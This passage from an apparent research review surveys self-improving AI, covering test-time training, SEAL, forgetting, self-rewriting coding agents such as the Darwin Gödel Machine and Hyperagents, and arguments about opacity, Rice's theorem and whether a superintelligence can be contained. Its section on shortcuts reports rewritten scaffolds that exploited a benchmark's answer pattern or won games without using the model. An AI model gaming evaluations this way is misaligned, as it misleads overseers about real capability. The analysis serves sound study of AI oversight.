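Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, using eight simplified puzzles and a small model of about a billion weights. The model solved none of the puzzles when the examples were only in its context. When it also trained on the examples, with training settings it had chosen without practice, 20% of attempts succeeded. With the best settings people had found, every attempt succeeded, but this is less impressive than it looks because Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the method could solve with good settings.

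Still, the experiment shows that changing weights can help a small model where context alone fails. It doesn't show lasting learning if the system discards the new weights. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish improvement that changes a system's state from improvement that comes from extra computation, such as trying more answers. Test-time training changes the state, but the change can be as temporary as information held in context.

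Google's Titans design keeps the core model frozen and runs a small memory network beside it. According to Transformer, the memory network changes its own weights whenever something surprising happens. This counts as self-modification, although the rule for changing the weights stays the same.

### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger and colleagues' main proposal, called SEAL, aims at lasting changes. Simply training a model on a new text teaches it surprisingly little. SEAL therefore has the model rewrite the text first, much as a student might turn a lecture into notes:

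1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications.
2. A training program adjusts the model's weights on the list.
3. The adjusted model answers questions without seeing the passage.
4. If its answers have improved, further training makes the model more likely to write lists of that kind.

The first three steps form the inner loop, in which the model learns one passage. The fourth step is part of an outer loop, in which the model learns to write better material to learn from.

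| Method | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| No training on the passage | 32.7% |
| Training on the passage alone | 33.5% |
| Adding the model's own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% |
| Adding implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% is the clearest evidence of learning to learn here, because the model and the passages stayed the same and only the model's skill in preparing material changed. On the grid puzzles, where the model chose how to transform the examples and set its own learning rate, practice raised the success rate from 20% to 72.5%, though that result rests on only 40 attempts.

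SEAL does not rewrite its learning code. Even when the model chooses its learning rate, it supplies a number to a training program that people wrote. People also wrote the prompt that asks for implications, though *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes it. The outer loop needs questions with known answers. It is also slow, because training requires hundreds of tests and testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds.

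### Forgetting old skills

When a network learns something new, it can lose what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because many skills depend on the same weights.

Suppose a network computes y = ax + bz, with both weights, a and b, equal to 1. It has learned that y is 2 when x and z are both 1. It then trains on a new fact, that y is 3 when x is 1 and z is 0. Since z is 0, the training changes only a, which rises to 3. The network now fits the new fact but outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both facts, but the network reaches them only if it keeps training on the old fact alongside the new one.

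When Zweiger and colleagues used SEAL to train a model on one passage after another, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse, though they did not collapse. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that rejects or scales down updates that would cause too much forgetting.

Behrouz and colleagues propose a phase they call sleep. The model first unlocks some unused weights and trains them to reproduce what its faster-changing parts have recently learned, so the new knowledge does not have to overwrite the old. It then "dreams" by writing its own practice material and training on it. On the single-passage test, the full method scored 48.9%, compared with 46.7% for SEAL in the same experiments. Without dreaming, it scored 35.7%.

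They also had models learn to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training. A model that relied on its context did well when it learned only one language, but lost most of its gains when it learned both in turn. A model with three stages of consolidation kept nearly all of its gains. So fixed weights preserve a model's original training but don't stop it from forgetting what it has learned in use.

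External memory has a similar problem, which *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls "functional forgetting". An entry still exists, but the search no longer finds it. If a system retrieves ten entries and the useful one ranks eleventh, the model doesn't see it. A bad entry is easy to find and delete, though, unlike a change spread over millions of weights.

The remedies change different things, and none requires a system to rewrite its own code. Developers already apply the remedy in the last row when they release a new version.

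| Remedy | What changes | Does it last? | What makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| External memory | Data | Yes | The model and its scaffold |
| Test-time training | Weights, often only in an adapter | Only if the system keeps them | A fixed training program, during use |
| SEAL | Weights | Yes | A fixed training program, using the model's own material |
| Retraining by developers | Weights | Yes | Engineers, between versions |

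Retraining can improve a model a lot. Chen, Parker and Bang (2026) report in *Thomson* that further training improved a freely available model about as much as several model generations would. But the deployed system does not make this change itself, and the improvement arrives only with the next version.

### Weights or memory

Patel believes that models must store what they learn in their weights. He argues that a store of past conversations from millions of users would grow without limit, whereas people compress their experience, which helps them generalise. He also thinks it wasteful that models learn nothing lasting from their work, because using them reveals their mistakes and what organisations need. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major obstacle, according to Transformer.

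The argument from compression is good, but a model can compress its notes too. After a thousand complaints, it could write one sentence about what angry customers usually want. Patel's case is strongest for skills that nobody can state in a sentence, like Molaison's mirror drawing. His remark that people have no division between fixed parameters and temporary activity is less convincing, since the brain seems to use a fast store and a slow one, and damage to the hippocampus can impair one while sparing the other.

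Some people go further and expect that a general AI will need to be able to reprogram itself during use, because it must invent new concepts and build on them. On one version of this view, a network with fixed weights would qualify if it treated the text in its context as a program to carry out. This version is easier to defend, but it drops the claim that weights or code must change, since a frozen model with good notes could meet the requirement.

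Others doubt the problem is that deep. Patel himself presents their argument that, although training may be inefficient, developers pay for it only once, and that a model that learns quickly within a long enough context could fit six months of job experience into it. The researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger systems to eventually seem indistinguishable from human learners without any special method. Mowshowitz thinks models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. That may be true, but it concerns their effects rather than their generality.

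Forecasts have not settled the question. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, suggested that continual learning might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be satisfactorily solved in 2026. Google Research's description of deployed models suggests that continual learning had not reached ordinary products by late October.

A harder test would be to remove a whole field, such as complexity theory, from a model's training data, then give the model the problems that led people to invent the field. If a model with fixed weights that could keep notes rebuilt the field over several months, that would be strong evidence that a system can accumulate new concepts without changing its weights. If it failed, the cause might be its fixed weights, poor notes or a lack of ability, and few human experts could pass the test alone.

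## AI agents that edit their own code

A system that can experiment with its own code might more easily find good ways of working. Since 2022, researchers have tested this idea with programs that rewrite their own source files. Most of these programs are coding agents, which are language models in a scaffold that lets them read, write and run code. An agent that can repair other people's programs can also try to improve its own scaffold.

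### Early systems

In *Self-Programming Artificial Intelligence Using Code-Generating Language Models*, Sheng and Padmanabhan (2022) describe a small Transformer that rewrote the lines of code that set its own size. They first trained it on pairs of programs that differed in one randomly changed setting, such as the number of layers. Then, in each of ten rounds, the model read its own source code and wrote eight altered versions. A fixed program briefly trained a network from each version, and the version with the lowest error became the new source if it beat the old one. One edit widened a layer from 1,024 units to 1,331.

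The model had learned only to make more or less random changes, so the improvement came from testing them. This is much like Turing's scheme of trying one child machine after another, with a program judging each one. The method differs from most later work because each edit produced a new network with newly trained weights.

Later systems mostly use large language models with frozen weights, which can propose an edit for a reason. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) mentions two predecessors of this kind. The Self-Taught Optimizer uses one program to generate others, then updates that program according to how good the generated ones are. Gödel Agent is a single system that both solves tasks and modifies itself.

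### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead of proving that they help. It starts with one simple agent, a frozen language model with a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. Each round goes as follows:

1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working children, but every agent has some chance.
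2. The parent analyses the logs of its own tests and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The outer program tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% in a run that took about two weeks. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves a tool for viewing particular lines of a file and replacing particular strings. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best.

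Zhang and colleagues ran the system with parts removed to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from fewer tasks than the scores above.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, so the parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

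In the third row, agents' code changes, but the agent that edits it never improves. This version still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so a fixed editor can produce more than half of the gain by rewriting scaffolds. The remaining 11 and 10 points are the evidence that it helps for an agent to become a better editor by editing itself. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a difference of 10 points is probably not due to chance.

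Removing the archive hurt performance far more. Without it, a bad edit impairs the agent's later edits, whereas the full system can return to an older agent or keep working on one that looks poor. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents. The archive mattered most, and it belongs to the outer program, which people designed and the agents cannot change.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over to other models, benchmarks and programming languages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used during the search, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. An agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages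 as one evolved on all the languages. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot gained little when the model changed, only 1.3 points with one version of Claude and 1.2 with another.

Another group later found less transfer. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, using the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score on those tasks rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. On two benchmarks not used in the search, the evolved agents scored about one point lower than the original. With a Qwen model, they gained 6 points on one of these benchmarks and nothing on the other.

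### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to decide what an agent should improve. It also relies on the fact that a better programmer is usually better at editing its own code. An agent that wrote poetry could become a much better poet without getting any better at modifying itself.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent's own code. The archive works much as before. At the start, the task agent passes the task to a language model and returns the answer. The meta agent receives the locations of the code and earlier results and the number of rounds remaining, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

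On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Zhang and colleagues then tried two tasks outside coding. In the first, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the second, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised writing rewards for making a four-legged robot walk forward, but the final test was to write one for getting the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. The best solution is to jump, which a reward for walking does not teach. The scores are medians of five runs.

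| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent kept throughout | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Existing solution made by people | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The agent improved less at paper review than its rise from 0.00 to 0.71 suggests. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning the format.

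The comparison with an unchanging meta agent has a similar weakness. The first meta agent was deliberately simple, and in most runs it never got the task agent to produce a usable review. The comparison shows that a poor meta agent benefits from being able to edit itself. A better test of fixed rules is the customised Darwin Gödel Machine, for which people wrote a suitable procedure for choosing improvements. It did slightly worse than hyperagents on both tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant.

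The most interesting experiment asked whether a better ability to improve carries over to a new field. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robots and gave them the job of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to produce better task agents, and during this time it could not change itself. The median gains were:

- 0.00 with the original meta agent and the original task agent
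- 0.10 with only the task agent carried over
- 0.62 with only the meta agent carried over
- 0.63 with both carried over.

Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing in the same test. The evolved meta agents had therefore carried over skill at making improvements, and their code gives some idea of what that skill involved. They had written a program to track scores across generations and a memory to store conclusions and plans. In one note, they recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, generation 64 was better balanced, and the next version should combine their strengths.

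Earlier experience seems mainly to help hyperagents improve faster. After 200 rounds of self-editing, those with earlier experience reached 0.64 on grading and those starting from nothing reached 0.61, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-improvement that accelerates or continues without limit.

### What the agents cannot change

All three systems have parts that remain outside their control.

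| System | What it can edit | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sheng and Padmanabhan's model | The code that sets its size | The training examples and the rule for choosing a version |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its prompts, tools and way of working | The language model's weights, the benchmark, the archive, the choice of parents and the procedure for proposing features |
| Hyperagents | The same, and the procedure for proposing and making edits | The language model's weights, the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

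Whether these agents learn to learn in the strict sense depends on what counts as their learning algorithm. If the algorithm is the whole cycle of choosing a parent agent, editing it, testing the child and keeping it, none of them qualifies, because people wrote the rules for choosing and testing. If it is only the way an agent produces edits, the Darwin Gödel Machine partly qualifies. Its agents work with tools that earlier agents improved, but a fixed procedure determines how they look for improvements.

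Hyperagents come closer, since the meta agent can rewrite itself, and in this they resemble the success-story algorithm. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues also let hyperagents modify the procedure that chooses parents. But a hyperagent cannot change the language model that works out each edit. An agent could in principle rewrite the script that trains its model, but the Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves this to future work because training takes so much computation.

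*Dalek* (Xie, 2026) presents a machine that can install and replace its own parts. Xie argues that self-written parts add no computing power, because an agent could run the same code once as a throwaway script. Installed code, however, survives a restart, is available to other parts, and passes to copies of the machine. In one run, Xie removed the part that handles reproduction and supplied a short specification, from which a language model wrote a 2,112-character replacement. The machine used the new part to copy itself, and the copy used it to make a third machine.

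Saved notes have much the same advantages. If Xie is right, the practical question is what an agent gains by storing what it has learned as code instead of text.

### Rewriting against extra attempts

A rewritten scaffold may score higher just because it does more work on each task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, learned to attempt a task several times. Measuring how much the rewriting itself adds requires giving the original scaffold the same resources.

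Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). They tested three language models from Anthropic and OpenAI on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Each method was limited to five rounds. The method that rewrote a shared scaffold was Agentic Harness Engineering, not the Darwin Gödel Machine. The scores are averages over the three models.

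| Use of the budget | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | – |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Rewriting one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Rewriting the scaffold for each task separately | 71.8% | 85.6% |

In the first column, the agent had to judge its own work. In the second, it could use the tests that determine the official score, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts passed. Few users have such tests, so the first column is the better guide to ordinary use. Retrying the task with the scaffold unchanged gave the best result in both columns.

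Wang and colleagues also had the system evolve a scaffold on 45 tasks, choose a version using 10 more, and then attempt 34 new ones. The original and rewritten scaffolds both averaged 63.2% on the new tasks.

The researchers suspect that improving the scaffold helps little on Terminal-Bench because a simple one is enough for most of the tasks the models can solve. They therefore tested agents on the 25 public puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The agents could take up to 2,000 actions and revise parts of their scaffold as they played.

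| What the agent could revise | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 21.1% |
| Its memory | 59.3% | 25.9% |
| Its memory, tools and instructions | 77.5% | 38.2% |

Rewriting clearly helped here, and the last two rows suggest that an agent can gain more from new tools and instructions than from notes alone. One tool the agents wrote compared successive screens. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8% with a fixed scaffold and 100% when it could revise everything. Rewriting helped less on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, where it raised the average from 48.3 to 54.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

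This is the best evidence so far that editing code helps an agent learn something unfamiliar. But its advantage over keeping notes may depend on the model. Wang and colleagues mention that the scaffold they started from, which originally revised only its memory, had already scored perfectly on the same 25 games with the stronger Claude Opus 5.

### Shortcuts in the rewritten code

A rewritten scaffold can also score higher by exploiting peculiarities of the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the gain from rewriting into three parts:

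gain = overfitting + extra computation + remainder

When an agent edits its own scaffold, some of the gain in its score may come from overfitting or extra computation. To measure overfitting, researchers disable any shortcuts they can find in the new scaffold and see how far its score falls. To measure the effect of extra computation, they give the old scaffold as much computation as the new one uses and see how far its score rises. The rest of the gain is an upper limit on real improvement, since they may have missed some shortcuts. In one case, a small Qwen model gained 27.1 points on SWE-bench. About 6 points came from overfitting and 6 from extra computation, leaving about 15.

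Ding and colleagues studied 21 cases with a clear gain. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, so at most about a third was real improvement.

Some of the shortcuts were blatant. In 21 of the 35 multiple-choice mathematics questions used during one search, one option was that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was right every time, and all three rewriting systems in the study discovered this. The pattern also held in the questions reserved for testing, where one small model got all 53 questions with this option right but only 22 of the other 71. In a game of household tasks, another scaffold grew from 66 lines to 503 and won every game in the search without calling the language model.

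Most of these cases are not strictly self-modification, because a strong model edited a weaker model's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 edited its own scaffold on three benchmarks. It gained nothing on SWE-bench. Its gain in mathematics came entirely from the shortcut, and three-quarters of its gain on a creativity test came from extra computation.

Other models did better on SWE-bench, where the remainder made up 54% to 100% of each clear gain. Even there, two of the scaffolds whose gain was all remainder did worse than the originals on new tasks. Neither this study nor the one by Wang and colleagues tested the Darwin Gödel Machine itself. Its success on a second benchmark suggests that it learned more than shortcuts, but the reruns by Ren and colleagues give some reason for doubt. Its extra attempts may also account for some of its gains.

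### Improving without a score

If optimising for a benchmark encourages shortcuts, one remedy is to hide the benchmark from the agent. Ren and colleagues built a system called ELITE that does this. In each round, the agent writes seven versions of itself, each with a different improvement. It then reads their code, decides which changes are compatible and writes a new version that combines them. Automatic checks make sure that the program still runs, but nothing measures how well it solves tasks.

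On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the same starting agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%, almost as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and took about 5 hours instead of 43. It also did better on the two benchmarks not used in the search, gaining 9.3 and 5.3 points. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the final score on SWE-bench Pro was 59.4%, no better than at the start.

An agent can choose useful edits by reading code, without using a benchmark. In one ELITE run, the first accepted rewrite raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, which suggests the starting scaffold had obvious gaps. But ELITE also improved an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, from 71.7% to 83.3% with Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model.

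Editing a scaffold can greatly improve an agent's performance. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports raising a freely available Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing its weights. Before an agent edits itself, the system may show it records of its own work on two different tasks, or another agent's attempt at a task that it failed itself. These comparisons make it easier to tell a general weakness from a one-off failure.

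### Sufficient for some gains

These experiments show that self-editing can be enough to produce some gains. Agents have improved at programming, judging papers and playing unfamiliar games without an engineer choosing the edits. The gains are usually smaller in better controlled comparisons.

Experiments that switch off self-editing cannot show that it is necessary. If the score falls, researchers learn only that one fixed program does worse. Another fixed program might do as well or better, and the customised Darwin Gödel Machine nearly did as well in paper review.

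The experiments also produced fixed programs that work, since researchers can freeze the best agent's code at the end of a run. In the grading test, the evolved meta agents achieved their gain of 0.63 with their own code frozen. The system found that code by editing itself, but an engineer who wrote the same code by hand would have had an equally good improver from the start.

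## Arguments that designers cannot understand a general system's program

Premise 4 holds that designers cannot know, and therefore cannot understand, a program that rewrites itself. This matters in practice because agents that rewrite their own scaffolds already exist. There are at least five arguments for conclusions like this one. They concern different kinds of ignorance, and most would apply equally to a program that never changes.

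### Four kinds of opacity

A person can fail to know a program in at least four ways:

- They have not read it.
- They cannot explain why it gave a particular output.
- They cannot predict what it will do.
- They could not follow the whole computation even if they tried.

Someone can be ignorant in one of these ways but not in another. Most people have never read the program inside a pocket calculator, but they can predict that it will show 56 for 7 × 8. Graham could explain any decision of his spam filter by listing fifteen words and their scores, though he had not predicted that "ff0000" would be one of the words the filter used.

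How opaque a program is also depends on who is examining it. Turing put a small program on the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number. Turing could have worked out that output by hand, with enough patience, because he had the program.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines the last kind of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people because the computations are too fast and complex for any person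 or group to reproduce.

Suppose a simulation carries out 10^15 additions and multiplications. Someone who checked one operation every second, day and night, would need about 32 million years to check them all. Yet that person might have written the whole program, which could fit on a page. Humphreys points out that code becomes a simulation only when it runs. So a designer can know a program completely without being able to follow what happens when it runs, even if the program neither learns nor changes.

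Which elements matter also depends on the purpose. One mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. Similarly, a user who wants to know how often the spam filter loses real mail needs only its error rate, but someone who wants to repair the filter needs the table of scores. Anyone who defends premise 4 therefore has to state what knowledge is missing, who lacks it, and what they need it for.

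### Turing's ignorant teacher

Turing's remark in 1950 about the teacher of a learning machine amounts to a short argument:

1. What a learning machine does depends on its education as well as its construction.
2. The teacher gives lessons and sees the results, but does not set the machine's internal state directly.
3. So the teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside.

Turing thought a teacher's ignorance of what happens inside a learning machine would be greatest late in the education of a machine with a well-tried design. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, though he admitted that even this is a struggle.

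But he added in the same sentence that the teacher may still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. A schoolteacher, for example, can be fairly sure that a pupil will get a long division right without knowing anything about the pupil's brain cells.

One can object that a machine's teacher, unlike a schoolteacher, may be able to look inside the pupil. In the machine with built-in logic that Turing imagined, the store might contain "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" and "Everything that teacher says is true". The machine combines these into an order and starts its homework. Anyone with access to the store can read the two propositions and see why. The store is harder to read if it holds what the machine has learned as millions of numbers with no obvious meaning, but then the difficulty comes from the store's size and form. The argument shows that someone can teach a machine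 without learning how it works, not that nobody can find out. The argument also doesn't require the machine to rewrite itself, since the part of Turing's machine that carries out orders stays the same.

Turing also argued that people can fail to predict what a machine will do even if it doesn't learn. In 1843 Ada Lovelace had written that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. One version of her objection is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. He thought the objection wrongly assumed that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

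### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, was more worried by this ignorance than Turing was. His argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) concerns time:

1. Machines act much faster than people, and learning machines develop strategies that their programmers did not foresee.
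2. People can prevent a machine from doing harm only if they understand what it is doing in time to step in.
3. Understanding a machine may take longer than the machine takes to act.
4. So people may understand the machine too late to control it.

Wiener accepted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but he added that this might take years or even generations, far too long for the understanding to be useful.

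His main example was the checkers (draughts) program at IBM, which could beat the person who programmed it after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. Such a program scores each possible move by multiplying several factors by weights and adding the results. Now and then it stops playing and searches its record of past games for the weights that best separate wins from losses.

Suppose the program scores moves on only two factors, pieces gained and freedom to move, each with a weight of 1. A move that gains one piece but loses two units of freedom scores 1 − 2 = −1, while a move that leaves both unchanged scores 0, so the program makes the second move. If its record leads it to raise the weight of pieces to 3, the first move scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the program chooses that one instead. The programmer can explain either choice with this arithmetic, but predicting it in advance would have required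 working through all the games.

Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, disagreed with Wiener in *Science* later in 1960. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. Samuel (1981) still disagreed two decades later. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he described Wiener's later concern with automation as almost paranoid and accused those who shared it of blaming the computer for human failings.

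Samuel's reply does not really answer Wiener's argument. Samuel seems right about where the program's behaviour comes from, since every change in the weights followed from his rules and the games. But a student can know Euclid's axioms without knowing every theorem that follows from them. Samuel put in the rules for adjusting the weights, and the program became a better player than he was, which makes it a counterexample to his reply if "put in" means "known to the programmer".

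A better objection is that people can often choose how fast a machine acts. Operators can make a machine wait for approval before any step they could not reverse. Waiting takes time, and competitors may not do it. The problem therefore remains, but it becomes one of how people use machines.

Not all of Wiener's examples involve a lack of understanding, either. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making far more bottles than anyone will buy. The owner might understand the program perfectly but lack a sensible goal for the factory and a timely report on the stock.

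Wiener wrote that machines can outrun human understanding because they are fast, even when they are no more intelligent than people. His argument doesn't depend on machines modifying themselves, although he described the brain as a system that can modify itself into a new machine and expected machines to move in that direction.

### Drift

Only one of the arguments is specifically about programs that rewrite themselves:

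1. Designers know a program because they wrote or read its text.
2. A program that rewrites itself will eventually run a different text.
3. So the designers will no longer know the program that is running.

Turing's 1947 lecture describes instructions changed "out of all recognition", but it does not conclude that people could not find out what the new instructions were. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives another version of the argument. According to the post, neural networks can "drift" into arrangements that nobody can analyse, because they tend to diverge from their starting conditions as they learn. The post mentions self-modifying code as a further cause for concern, but the drift it describes comes from ordinary training, in which a fixed procedure adjusts the weights.

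Repeated rewriting can replace most of a program's text. If each rewrite of a 1,000-line program replaces 20 lines chosen at random, about half the original lines remain after 35 rewrites, and fewer than 2% remain after 200. Designers who had read only the first version would then know almost nothing about the text that is running.

But the designers could read the current version, which still has 1,000 lines. If they wanted to know how it came about, they could read all 200 changes, or 4,000 lines. An experienced programmer could do that in a few days if the code were reasonably clear. The argument therefore shows that designers' knowledge goes out of date, not that they cannot renew it. They could fail to renew it if the rewrites came faster than anyone could read them, which is Wiener's point about speed, or if the new code were too long or complicated to understand.

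Programs written by people can also become hard to understand. After employees have edited a company's software for twenty years and its original author has retired, there may be nobody left who knows why some parts exist. But somebody at least looked at each change when making it, whereas a program that rewrites itself may be running code that no person has ever read. This is a real loss, though it is the easiest of the four kinds of opacity to remedy.

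Designers may also know something important about a program without knowing its code. Suppose a fixed check rejects any rewrite that could write to a certain file, and the program cannot alter or avoid the check. After a thousand rewrites, the designers may not recognise a single line, but they still know that the program will not write to that file.

### Rice's theorem

The first three arguments concern what people manage to find out. The fourth uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can and cannot do, and seems to set an absolute limit on what anyone could find out.

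One argument starts with the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D runs forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

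Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the early 1950s. His theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program computes, not how it is written, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

The proof shows that a program which could decide such a property could also solve the halting problem. Take the property of doubling every number, and suppose that a checker could recognise all the programs that have it. To find out whether some program M stops on an input w, one would proceed as follows:

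1. Write a new program that receives a number y, runs M on w and ignores the result.
2. If that run ever ends, have the new program output 2y.
3. Ask the checker whether the new program doubles every number.

The new program doubles every number if M stops on w and never outputs anything otherwise. The checker could therefore be used to decide whether M stops on w, which no program can do in every case. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which replaces "output 2y" with any program that has the property in question. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, the proof uses a program that lacks it.

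The theorem does not rule out a checker whose only errors are rejections of harmless programs. For example, a checker could reject every program that contains an instruction to delete files. It would never pass a program that deletes a file with that instruction, but it would also reject harmless programs that contain the instruction but never run it.

### Whether a superintelligence can be contained

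The best-known use of these results in the debate about AI is by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They consider a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any person, and ask whether a control program could stop it whenever it was about to harm people. In outline, their argument is:

1. To contain the machine, the control program must decide whether a program R will harm people when it runs on an input D.
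2. No program can decide this for every R and D.
3. A superintelligence must be able to run any program on any input.
4. So no program can guarantee to contain a superintelligence.

They prove the second step with a program that runs any chosen program T on an input I and then does something harmful. It does harm only if T stops, so a perfect detector of harm would solve the halting problem. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

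The proof of the second step is sound, but it only rules out a single method that works for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that designers are interested in the particular program they are building. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no general method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have proved that whole operating systems meet their specifications, partly by writing the systems in a way that made the proofs possible.

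Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that these restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. To help with epidemics or poverty, they say, it would need a programming language that can express any computation and input about the whole state of the world. CSER answers that designers could build the AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary.

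That answer was probably easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, because coding agents now write and run new programs all day, and users value them for it. But an agent that can run any program can still limit the programs it runs. If it stops each one after an hour, it no longer matters whether the program would ever have finished. A designer can also know that a piece of code can't delete the user's files, without knowing what the code computes, if it runs behind a barrier that blocks access to them. The barrier is a particular program, which the designer can try to verify, though barriers can have faults too.

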